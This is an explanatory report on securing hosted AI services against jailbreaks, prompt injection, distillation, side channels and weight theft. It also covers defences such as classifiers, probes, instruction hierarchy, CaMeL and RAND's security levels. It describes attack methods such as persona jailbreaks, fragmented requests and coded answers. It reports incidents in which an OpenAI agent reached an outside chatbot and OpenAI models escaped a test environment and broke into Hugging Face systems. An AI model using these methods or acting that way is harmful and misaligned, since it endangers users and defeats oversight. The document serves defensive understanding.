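# How commercial AI services are secured against attack, and why no common standard exists for judging them

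## What do AI providers have to protect, and from whom?

A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Few people or firms run the models they use. Instead, a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google hosts the model in data centres and sells access over the internet, and customers, from lone developers to banks, build their own products on top. The provider's safeguards against attack and misuse are training that makes the model refuse certain requests, filters on inputs and outputs, limits on accounts, and ordinary computer security around the machines.

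Every provider designs, tests and describes these safeguards in its own way. Buyers have no common test for comparing how well services withstand attack, and no agreed list of requirements covers a whole service. This is partly because different parties control different parts of a service, and attackers have different goals.

### One request through five layers

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) divides a hosted service into five layers. Suppose an insurer's claims assistant runs on a rented model, and a policyholder asks it whether their policy covers a flooded kitchen.

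The request starts in the fourth layer, context assembly, which belongs to the insurer. The insurer's software builds one long text from its standing instructions (the system prompt), the question, the relevant pages of the policy, and perhaps a plumber's estimate that the policyholder uploaded. That text goes to the provider's interface, the third layer, which checks the insurer's account, applies usage limits and content rules, and counts the tokens (words or pieces of words) that providers bill for. The serving software in the second layer then schedules the request alongside other customers' requests and processes several together on the same chips. It often stores its work on the start of a prompt so that the next request with the same start runs faster.

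Model supply is the first layer, at the bottom. It holds the model weights (the numbers learned in training), the training data, and any versions that customers have fine-tuned by briefly training the model further on their own examples. Many of the datasets and software libraries in this layer come from outside suppliers. The result travels back up and leaves through the fifth layer, output. It may be a paragraph on the policyholder's screen or an action such as opening a claim.

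In this scheme, the provider operates the first three layers and the customer operates the fourth. No single party operates the fifth. In the example, the insurer's software carries out the action and the policyholder decides what to do with the text.

The division depends on how the customer buys. Some customers use the public interface. Banks, hospitals and governments often have the weights run in an environment they control or audit. Others buy through a reseller and cannot verify for themselves which model is behind the reseller's interface. In a fourth arrangement, pieces of one model run on machines that belong to different parties. A buyer therefore learns little from a security claim about "the model" without knowing which of these arrangements it describes.

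### The assets and the attackers

Zhou and colleagues list six kinds of asset. The model's weights are among the most valuable, since anyone who copies them has the model. Customers own their system prompts and application logic, and their users own the questions, files and conversation histories that pass through the service. The list also includes training and fine-tuning data, and service resources (computing time, quotas and bills). The sixth kind is the model's behaviour, meaning its adherence to the provider's rules about what to refuse and whose instructions take priority, which has no close counterpart in ordinary software.

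The user is the attacker that researchers study most, appearing in 65 of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues coded. Users typically try to make the model break its provider's rules. A jailbreak is an input that does this, for example by asking the model to play a character to whom the rules do not apply. The US standards institute NIST (2025) similarly defines it as an attack by the system's main user that aims to get around restrictions on output. Users who can fine-tune the model have a more direct way to remove these restrictions. In one experiment that Zhou and colleagues cite, ten training examples costing less than $0.20 undid the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old.

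Some attackers never contact the service. They place instructions in a web page, file or tool result to divert a model from its user's task. This is called indirect prompt injection, as distinct from the direct form, in which a user types instructions that override the customer's. The indirect form puts at risk whatever the assistant can reach, often the user's data. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that researchers at Google and the security firm Forcepoint found such instructions on real websites. Some were meant to make AI agents hand over access keys, and one page contained a complete payment order for agents able to pay. Google measured a 32% relative rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, but neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

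Providers have to protect each customer's prompts from other customers. Some providers store prompts they have processed so that their software can respond faster to a new prompt with the same opening. Someone using the same machines can therefore guess at another customer's text and tell from the response time whether the guess was right. Researchers audited 17 commercial providers in the second half of 2024 and found that eight stored prompts this way, including seven that shared the store across users, according to Zhou and colleagues.

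A thief or insider wants the model's weights. An engineer with access to the storage system might copy them, or an intruder might take over the engineer's account. Zhou and colleagues have no class for this attacker because their scope excludes general cloud security. The omission is defensible in a survey of attacks on the service itself, but it is a large one for anyone who wants a complete picture of a provider's security.

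Suppliers can endanger the provider's machines. A scan of Hugging Face, the main public library of models, found 100 malicious files, 91 of them models and 9 of them scripts for loading datasets, that ran hidden code as soon as someone loaded them.

Finally, the provider or reseller may cheat the customer. Zhou and colleagues give an exact definition of what the customer should get. Let M* be the model in the contract and S whatever actually answers. For every request x, two conditions must hold:

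- D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε: the distribution of answers from S stays within an agreed distance of the distribution from M*, where ε leaves room for harmless numerical differences between machines.
- c(S, x) = π(τ(x)): the bill equals the published price for the number of tokens that the service really used.

A customer who sees only single answers can check neither condition. In mid-2024 researchers compared the output of Meta's Llama models from nine providers with the output of the weights Meta had published. Of 31 endpoints (service addresses for one model each), 11 gave measurably different output. A provider may have compressed the model to save money or made a mistake in its software, so the differences do not prove fraud. The second condition is even harder to check for models that reason at length before they answer, because providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens, which often outnumber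 the visible ones by more than ten to one.

A single application can face several of these attackers at once. Zhou and colleagues describe a case in which hidden instructions on a web page enter the prompt and the assistant sends its context to the attacker. In the same case, another customer recovers the system prompt from response times, and a reseller substitutes a cheaper model and overcounts the tokens. A safeguard against one of these attacks does not stop the others, so a buyer should not treat a test of that safeguard as evidence that the whole service is secure.

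### Why instructions and data share one channel

The insurer's instructions, the policyholder's question and the plumber's estimate deserve very different levels of trust, but the model processes them together as one sequence of tokens through the same layers of the network. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) states that models therefore have no hard boundary between instructions and data. Zhou and colleagues count five boundaries in a hosted service between parties that have reason to distrust one another, and the one between instructions and data is the only one that current models do not enforce at all.

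*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that uses a model to score CVs. An applicant adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model treats the hidden text as an instruction, even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

Security engineers know a similar flaw from databases. A website puts the visitor's search term into a command written in SQL, the usual database language, and on a poorly written site a visitor could type something that the database would run as a further command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command in advance so that the database cannot interpret the visitor's text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in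 LLM Agents* (2026) explains why the same fix is not available for prompt injection. SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, but natural language does not, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. A provider can train a model to give less weight to instructions inside documents, which makes the attack less likely to work, but this training cannot guarantee that the model will never follow them.

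David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, because the comparison leads developers to expect a fix. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can persuade to use its privileges on the outsider's behalf. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

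One preprint makes a stronger claim. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in present architectures. The argument has three parts:

- Once all tokens share one internal representation, the model cannot reliably recover where each came from.
- Untrusted text enters the same computation that determines what the model does next.
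- A finite amount of training cannot cover the unlimited number of ways to phrase one instruction.

Even if the proof holds, it rules out only a perfect defence inside the model. It doesn't establish how rare successful attacks could become, and it doesn't exclude controls outside the model or future designs with separate channels, which the preprint recommends. The preprint compares prompt injection to buffer overflows, memory errors that engineers contained only after decades of layered defences and a move to safer programming languages. David C classes buffer overflows, unlike prompt injection, among the flaws that can be fixed at the root. The disagreement is mostly about the long run, since both positions imply that no provider can ship a patch that ends the problem for services on sale today.

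A buyer comparing providers can ask whether each has patched an ordinary flaw. Resistance to prompt injection is harder to compare because it is measured by the share of attempts that succeed, which can't be interpreted without knowing who attacked, how and how often. The buyer also needs to know what the tester counted. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* points out that the presence of an injected instruction and the success of the attack are separate events, so a filter that detects suspicious text does not measure whether the model would have obeyed it.

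### Theft and misuse

AI providers have to protect a model's weights from theft and prevent users from jailbreaking the model, which means getting it to do work the provider forbids. Someone who copies the weights can run the model outside the provider's control, while a jailbreaker uses it where the provider hosts it. These threats need separate defenses, because securing the stored weights doesn't prevent jailbreaks, and a model's refusal of dangerous requests doesn't make its weights harder to copy.

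Model extraction, the reconstruction of all or part of a model from its service's answers, falls between the two. Research that NIST cites has found that this method cannot produce an exact copy. It can still recover parts of a model. Zhou and colleagues recount that researchers recovered one internal layer of OpenAI production models for less than $20 in queries, and that providers then restricted the interface features that had made this possible.

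The more common method is distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Another campaign, active from the first week of July 2026, targeted the internal record that OpenAI's models produce while working through a task. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators obtained this material by manipulating ordinary interactions with the models, without breaking encryption or entering a database.

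How much someone gains by copying a model is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which imitation reproduced a model's style but rarely its capability. Anthropic says that competitors can acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but if its count of accounts is right, somebody thought the answers were worth considerable effort. It is also debatable whether such copying is morally theft. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the accusing firms have themselves been accused of training on other people's data without permission.

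People can misuse a model without having a copy of it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes six months of cyber operations in which suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals used Claude. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of 212 malicious services for sale on underground markets. The sellers had either jailbroken public AI services or used uncensored models.

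Misuse is best treated as a security problem, like theft, rather than only as a matter of content policy. Both involve an opponent who studies the defence and changes tactics, which separates security from reliability. Theft also leads to misuse. A provider's filters and account limits are outside the model, so they do not apply to stolen weights, and Anthropic argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to retain its safeguards. According to NIST, extraction is also often a step towards other attacks, since an attacker who knows a model's weights and design can mount stronger ones.

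Weight theft and jailbreaks differ in how one can tell that they have happened. Weight theft has occurred if an unauthorized copy of the weights has left the provider's systems. Whether a response counts as a jailbreak depends on the provider's own rules, and one provider may allow what another forbids.

### Standards, benchmarks, audits and certificates

People who argue about AI security use five words that are easy to run together, and a cycle helmet helps to separate them.

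A standard is a published set of requirements against which anyone can check the products of several makers. A helmet standard, for example, includes a limit on the shock that may reach the head in a drop from a given height, and a helmet either passes or fails. A benchmark is a fixed test procedure that yields comparable results. A laboratory might drop thirty models of helmet in the same way and publish a score for each, and two helmets that both meet the standard can get very different scores.

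An audit checks whether a firm does what it claims or what a standard demands. An auditor of a helmet maker, for example, visits the factory, reads the test records and checks whether the foam in this month's helmets matches the foam in the approved sample. Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body, normally after tests or an audit, that a product or firm meets a named standard. The buyer sees it as a label inside the helmet. It covers only what the standard covers, so a certificate for the factory's record-keeping doesn't show how well the helmet protects its wearer in a crash.

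Assurance, the broadest of the five, is evidence that someone has checked and that gives others grounds to trust a claim. Any of the other four can contribute to it, but the maker's word alone is not enough. For example, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new methods have cut the data harvested from the company's models by around 90 to 99%, based on the company's own early evidence. That claim would become assurance if an outsider examined the counting method and confirmed the result.

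An AI service is harder to test than a helmet for two reasons. Attackers adjust to each new safeguard, whereas the pavement does not change in response to a helmet's design. A provider can also alter the model, its filters or the serving software a week after the test, while a helmet stays the same.

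## How do providers stop hostile prompts and hidden instructions?

A provider can check a request when it arrives, while the model processes it, before sending the answer, and days later when staff review the account. Each check stops some attacks and misses others, so large providers use several together. This section again uses the insurer's claims assistant as an example.

### Account checks and vetted access

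The provider's interface first identifies the account behind a request. It can turn away suspended accounts and limit requests per minute, which slows attackers who need thousands of tries. These checks take almost no computing power. They do not stop someone who steals an access key or opens accounts under false names, as happened in the distillation campaigns against Anthropic.

For the riskiest capabilities, a provider can limit access to people it has vetted. OpenAI does this with Daybreak, a programme for cyber defence, and Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article. Vetting helps because the text of a request often doesn't reveal whether it is dangerous. For example, a bank's security team and a criminal may ask about the same software weakness. But legitimate researchers without a well-known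 employer may wait for approval or never get it. A vetted user can also misuse the access or have their account stolen.

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge before they offer a model, by filtering the training data or making the finished model unlearn particular material. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, lists this among its members' common measures. A jailbreak can't extract information that a model doesn't contain, but biologists and security engineers often need the same information for ordinary work.

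### Ranking instructions by source

When the insurer's software assembles the prompt, it labels each part as system prompt, user's question or tool result. Nothing forces the model to treat the parts differently, so developers train it to rank the system prompt above the user's question and the question above any tool result.

Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described one way to do this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They generated examples in which lower-ranked text contained instructions, then trained the model to follow those that agreed with higher-ranked instructions and to answer as if any conflicting text were absent. The trained model should read the price in the plumber's estimate and ignore a hidden line telling it to approve the claim.

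This training adds no cost per request, but it can make an assistant less useful, because users sometimes want it to follow instructions in a document, such as those on page two of a form they have uploaded.

The ranking is a learned tendency and can fail. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of common jailbreaks by the research group FAR.AI, notes that models sometimes treat tool definitions and results as more authoritative than the user's input, which reverses the intended order. Ranking also gives little protection when the attacker is the customer. Anyone who buys programming access can write the system prompt, and attackers often use it to set up a persona that complies with forbidden requests.

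### Input classifiers and refusal training

A guard classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it scores as harmful. An input classifier scores each prompt before the main model answers, and the provider sets the threshold above which the classifier blocks a prompt. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. After a new attack, the provider can retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

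Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell filters of this kind to customers who build their own applications. Microsoft's Prompt Shields looks for jailbreaks in the user's prompt and for hidden instructions in attached documents. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails screens for prompt attacks, blocks topics the customer chooses and detects personal data. Google's Model Armor screens prompts and responses for injections, harmful content, malicious web addresses and sensitive data. Amazon and Google let customers choose how strict the filters are, so two firms using the same product may have quite different protection.

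An input classifier checks only the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes attackers who scattered a forbidden request in harmless-looking fragments through a longer text. The classifier let the fragments through, and the main model put them together.

If a prompt gets past the filter, the main model may still refuse it. Developers train models to decline forbidden requests, which also requires no second model at run time. This training works well against plain requests but much less well against disguised ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Anthropic study, found that Claude without classifiers refused only 14% of jailbreak attempts in a test about chemical weapons. Attackers often encode or translate a request because, as Timm and colleagues explain, this can put it into a form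 on which the model has had less safety training. Training the model to refuse more readily risks turning away nurses who ask about overdoses and students who ask about explosives.

### Monitors of reasoning and internal activations

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a provider can run a second model over that text to look for signs of trouble. An agent diverted by a hidden instruction may mention its new task in the reasoning several steps before it acts. This monitoring is expensive because the second model has to process far more text than the user sees, and it is useful only if the reasoning reflects what the first model goes on to do. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI evaluates this during training and before release, because a model that writes down an intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

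A monitor that raises an alarm without blocking anything leaves time for damage. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent working on a training task that involved search used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours. No outsider had attacked the agent, though the same delay would matter in an attack. OpenAI has since described a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, although people still need time to decide to give that instruction.

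Providers can also monitor the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces for each token. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

p(t) = σ(w · h(t) + b)

Here h(t) stands for the activations at token t, w and b are learned, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the sum over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not cause a whole answer to be flagged as harmful. Their training labels covered complete exchanges, but the probe has to score an exchange while it is still in progress. A harmful exchange may open with an innocent paragraph, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that paragraph as innocent. The researchers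 therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm.

Probes need little computation because they reuse activations the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a version of Google's Gemma model with 27 billion parameters (learned numbers) needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. On roughly 7,000 recorded exchanges from red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Only the operator of a model can read its activations, so customers who buy access through an interface cannot add a probe.

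### Output classifiers and Anthropic's tests of them

An output classifier scores the answer as the model produces it and cuts it off if the score gets too high. It can catch forbidden content even when the attacker has disguised the request. However, it has to run on every answer, and users may read the beginning of an answer before the classifier stops it. It can also miss coded language. Attackers have told models to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with innocuous words, and a classifier that checks only the answer may not flag the result.

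Anthropic has published detailed tests of its input and output filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. The rules on chemical weapons, for instance, allow explanations of school chemistry and block advice on purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues gave the rules to a model that had not been trained to refuse requests and had it write sample requests and answers, including some the rules allow and some they block. They translated and reworded the samples, disguised some with known jailbreak techniques, mixed in harmless text and trained the classifiers on the result. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new samples.

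The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on most forbidden requests in a field. An amateur trying to build a weapon that takes many difficult steps needs detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions and usually cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so one leaked answer is much less useful than a method that works almost every time. This reasoning applies less well when a single answer can cause the harm, as with a leaked password.

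Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When the graders required detail similar to the unprotected model's, nobody got more than six. One apparent success came from an error in the surrounding software, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

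The prototype refused substantially more requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, limited to chemical weapons, which raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. Over ten million requests, 0.38 points means 38,000 more refusals. The 3,000 hours of red teaming were done on the prototype, so quoting them alongside the practical version's figures makes the result look better than it is. The evidence for the practical version is an automated test in which it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts.

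Attackers found ways around the pair of filters, using the scattered requests and coded answers described above. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt. It took 50% more compute to run, so they added a first classifier that uses less compute, screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. In the final version, from January 2026, a linear probe does the screening and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

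The table gives the results that Cunningham and colleagues report, with refusals converted to the same scale as above. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious flaws found | Refusals per ten million real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
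| Previous generation, two separate filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 7,300 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 3,800 |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 3,600 |
| Probe followed by classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 5,000 |

The clearest improvement is that the final system needs about a fortieth of the computing of the single exchange classifier. Its refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a December 2025 trial in which the filter ran alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic compares this with the 0.38% of its first study. But its rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the fall came before the new design.

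The gain in security is less certain. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found between three and four serious flaws on average, and would have found one or none about one time in nine by chance alone. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between rounds of testing.

In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Paid participants also found none for the two-stage system without the probe, but expert testers outside the reward programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools. The final system may therefore also have a universal jailbreak that participants missed.

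The disguises that attackers use to get past the filters also make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two of these disguises, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker may therefore get a wrong answer. Because the drop varied between disguises, the researchers worry that somebody may find one that reduces accuracy less.

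All these tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they don't measure how well Claude resists instructions hidden in a document such as a plumber's estimate.

### Limits on tool use

Hidden instructions do most harm when a model can act on them. The insurer can give its assistant the ability to read policies and open claims, but not to pay them. It can also run the assistant in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and networks, and have a person confirm any action that is hard to undo. These limits still apply if the model follows an injected instruction. But they make the assistant less useful, and people who have to approve every step soon approve without reading. To reduce that burden for staff who use Codex, its programming assistant, OpenAI uses a feature called Auto-Review, which assesses actions and returns only the potentially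 risky ones to the user.

Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI later said the incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

A more radical approach is to design the application so that untrusted text never determines which actions the assistant takes. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed such a design, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts the values the program needs from the untrusted documents. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value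 came from, and checks that record against fixed rules before every tool call.

For example, the policyholder might ask the assistant to read the plumber's estimate and email them the total. The first model writes a three-step program: open the estimate, extract the total, and send it to the address in the policyholder's profile. Hidden text in the estimate can falsify the total, because the second model reads that text. It cannot add a fourth step or change the recipient, because the first model finished the program before any model opened the file.

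A filter that is itself a language model gives statistical protection, which holds for attacks like those in its tests. Adaptive attacks, which testers adjust to the particular defence, have broken many published filters. Zhou and colleagues call a guarantee empirical if it rests on testing against attacks and structural if it follows from how the system is built. CaMeL has a structural guarantee that no wording in a document can make the software break its rules. But somebody has to write the right rules, and CaMeL doesn't prevent a document from giving the user false information.

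CaMeL makes an assistant less flexible. Because the assistant plans before it reads, it cannot change its plan in response to what it finds, so it handles requests such as "do whatever the insurer's letter asks" poorly. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, against 84% for the same kind of assistant without the defence. Developers also have to write and maintain a rule for each tool. A bank that lets an assistant move money could reasonably accept these drawbacks, but a firm that wants a general research assistant may lose much of the usefulness it wanted.

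A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows what can happen without this separation. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's emails and files. The flaw, known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), let an outsider make Copilot disclose information over the network. Microsoft published an advisory on it in June 2025 and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. Aim Labs, the research team that discovered the flaw, said the attack required only one email to an employee, who did not have to click on anything. The email got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, and Copilot's answer then got past Microsoft's restrictions on links.

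Microsoft repaired the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. The attack was possible because the same assistant could read outsiders' emails, read confidential files and send data out. A filter has to recognise the hostile email among millions of ordinary ones. A rule that keeps confidential data away from addresses supplied by outsiders doesn't depend on recognising the email, but it will also block some legitimate messages.

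### Review of accounts after the event

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If the safeguards let through one attempt in a thousand, a person who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Filters that score each exchange separately cannot detect a pattern of repeated failures, so providers also monitor each account's activity over time.

OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for cyber and biological misuse, distillation and cases where the model itself misbehaved, 日本時事新聞 reports. Because they can combine information from several accounts, they may find an operation in which each single request looked innocent. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that when ChatGPT flags an attempt to create sexual material involving children, it removes the conversation, shows a warning and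 suspends access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account and a report to the police.

Review happens after the answer has been sent, so it cannot stop a dangerous answer from reaching the user. It also requires the provider to store conversations and sometimes read them, which some business customers forbid in their contracts. Someone who attacks only once leaves little evidence for a review to find.

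### How much protection do several layers add?

Suppose a provider uses an input classifier, refusal training and an output classifier, and each misses 10% of attacks. If the three fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all of them, so ten out of 10,000 succeed. If the same attacks defeat all three, 10% get through, the same as with a single defense, and 1,000 succeed.

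Even a small weakness shared by every layer can greatly raise the combined miss rate. Suppose that three layers each miss 10% of attacks overall. If 2% of attacks defeat all three, perhaps because they use a language that was rare in every layer's training data, and the layers fail independently on the rest, the combined miss rate is about 2.05%. That is 205 attacks in 10,000, of which 200 come from the shared weakness, so improving any one layer against the other attacks would hardly change the total. A buyer who multiplies a provider's published miss rates together is assuming independence, and may underestimate the combined rate by a factor of twenty or more.

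Cunningham and colleagues measured how closely the scores of different filters agreed on real jailbreak attempts. Two separate classifiers, both built from language models, agreed more than a probe and the small separate classifier did. So combining the probe with that classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe needs almost no computation. This is evidence that combining different kinds of safeguard helps more than combining several of the same kind. However, the test used a fixed collection of old attacks, and an attacker who knows about both filters can look for an input that defeats both.

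Timm and colleagues likewise recommend screening inputs, reasoning and outputs, so that one screen can catch what another misses. They estimate that the cost of breaking frontier models varies more than a hundredfold, which suggests that the choice and quality of the layers of screening matter a good deal.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say they deploy

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, describes four layers: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it from files and networks, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring with people ready to intervene. During training, OpenAI emphasises isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think training alone can yet prevent harm. Once the public has access, it relies more on the model's own training, on classifiers and on later investigation of accounts. A model and its safeguards must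 pass a safety review before each step towards release, and outsiders test the most capable models.

OpenAI's classifiers also work in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first stage checks whether an exchange concerns a dangerous subject such as biology, while Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak. A subject filter should be harder to fool with an unfamiliar trick, but it sends more ordinary biology questions to the second stage, which takes more compute.

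OpenAI has separate defences for its models' hidden reasoning, which competitors want as training material. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers adapted to the defences and tried to recover this reasoning. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. Letting the attackers adapt made the test more demanding, but OpenAI designed both the attack and the defence.

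Anthropic publishes more than OpenAI about how its classifiers work and where they failed, at least for weapons. FAR.AI and government AI institutes in the UK and US have also attacked versions of Anthropic's system.

In June 2025, Google described how it protects Gemini against hidden instructions. It trains the model on examples of these attacks, runs classifiers over emails and files, and surrounds untrusted text with reminders to stick to the user's task. It also removes suspicious links from answers, asks users to confirm risky actions, and tells them when it has blocked an attack.

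The three companies' safeguards overlap a good deal, but each company reports different things about them. Anthropic reports refusal rates and counts of flaws on weapons, while OpenAI reports a figure for the theft of hidden reasoning. Google's June 2025 description lists measures against prompt injection.

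## How do providers guard model weights and keep customers' data apart?

Providers use access rules, monitoring and special hardware to keep model weights from leaving their systems. Some of this hardware can also keep customers' text private and prove to customers which software is processing it.

### RAND's five security levels

Developers and researchers often grade the protection of weights on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND, a non-profit US research organisation, published the scale after interviewing 32 experts, most of them from AI companies, the security industry and government. The scale defines each level by the attacker that a system should withstand.

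| Level | Attacker | Examples | Independent layers of security required |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Individual hackers, and capable groups pursuing low-priority targets | None specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | 2 |
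| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The few operations that the strongest states put first | 8 |

RAND describes a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely thwart" its attacker, but for SL5, the highest level, it requires only that someone could plausibly claim this.

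To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND's researchers listed 38 routes to the weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each route was for each kind of attacker against an average technology company with basic security. A defence against a route generally first appears at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1. Eight routes scored 1 for every attacker up to criminal syndicates but higher for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against those routes.

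A provider's defenses against one kind of attack don't make up for gaps elsewhere. Good software security doesn't stop an employee who takes a bribe, and guarding the main copy of the weights doesn't help if an attacker can steal a forgotten copy from a poorly guarded server.

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A claim to have reached SL4 is therefore harder to interpret than a claim to SL2, even if the provider has done everything on the list. RAND also said its 2024 lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

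### The SL3 controls of August 2026

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls for the middle level, adapted from NIST SP 800-53, a general US government catalogue of security controls. The controls address 31 highly feasible routes of attack, and RAND designed them so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months.

The 2024 list for SL3 included vague entries such as "security-minded hardware sourcing", which two inspectors could easily interpret differently. Controls adapted from a catalogue that auditors already know should be easier to check. The six to 12 months is RAND's design target, but a company's progress will depend on what it already has in place. A company that implements all 262 controls will have prepared for organised crime and insiders, but not for a foreign intelligence service.

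### How the main controls work

From SL3 up, RAND's 2024 lists of controls include approval by more than one person for sensitive actions. For example, an engineer can't move the weights to a new group of machines until a second authorised person agrees, so one bribed employee or one stolen account is no longer enough to move them. The rule doesn't stop two people who collude, and it slows repairs when something breaks at night.

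Companies can also reduce the number of people with access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or impossible in a company where many researchers work on the model every day.

A restricted interface eases this conflict. Researchers rarely need the file that contains a model to test it, so the company can instead provide software that runs the model on request and returns the result, with no command for copying the weights. Under RAND's SL3 list, this software should be small and use as little outside code as possible, because any flaw in it could expose the weights.

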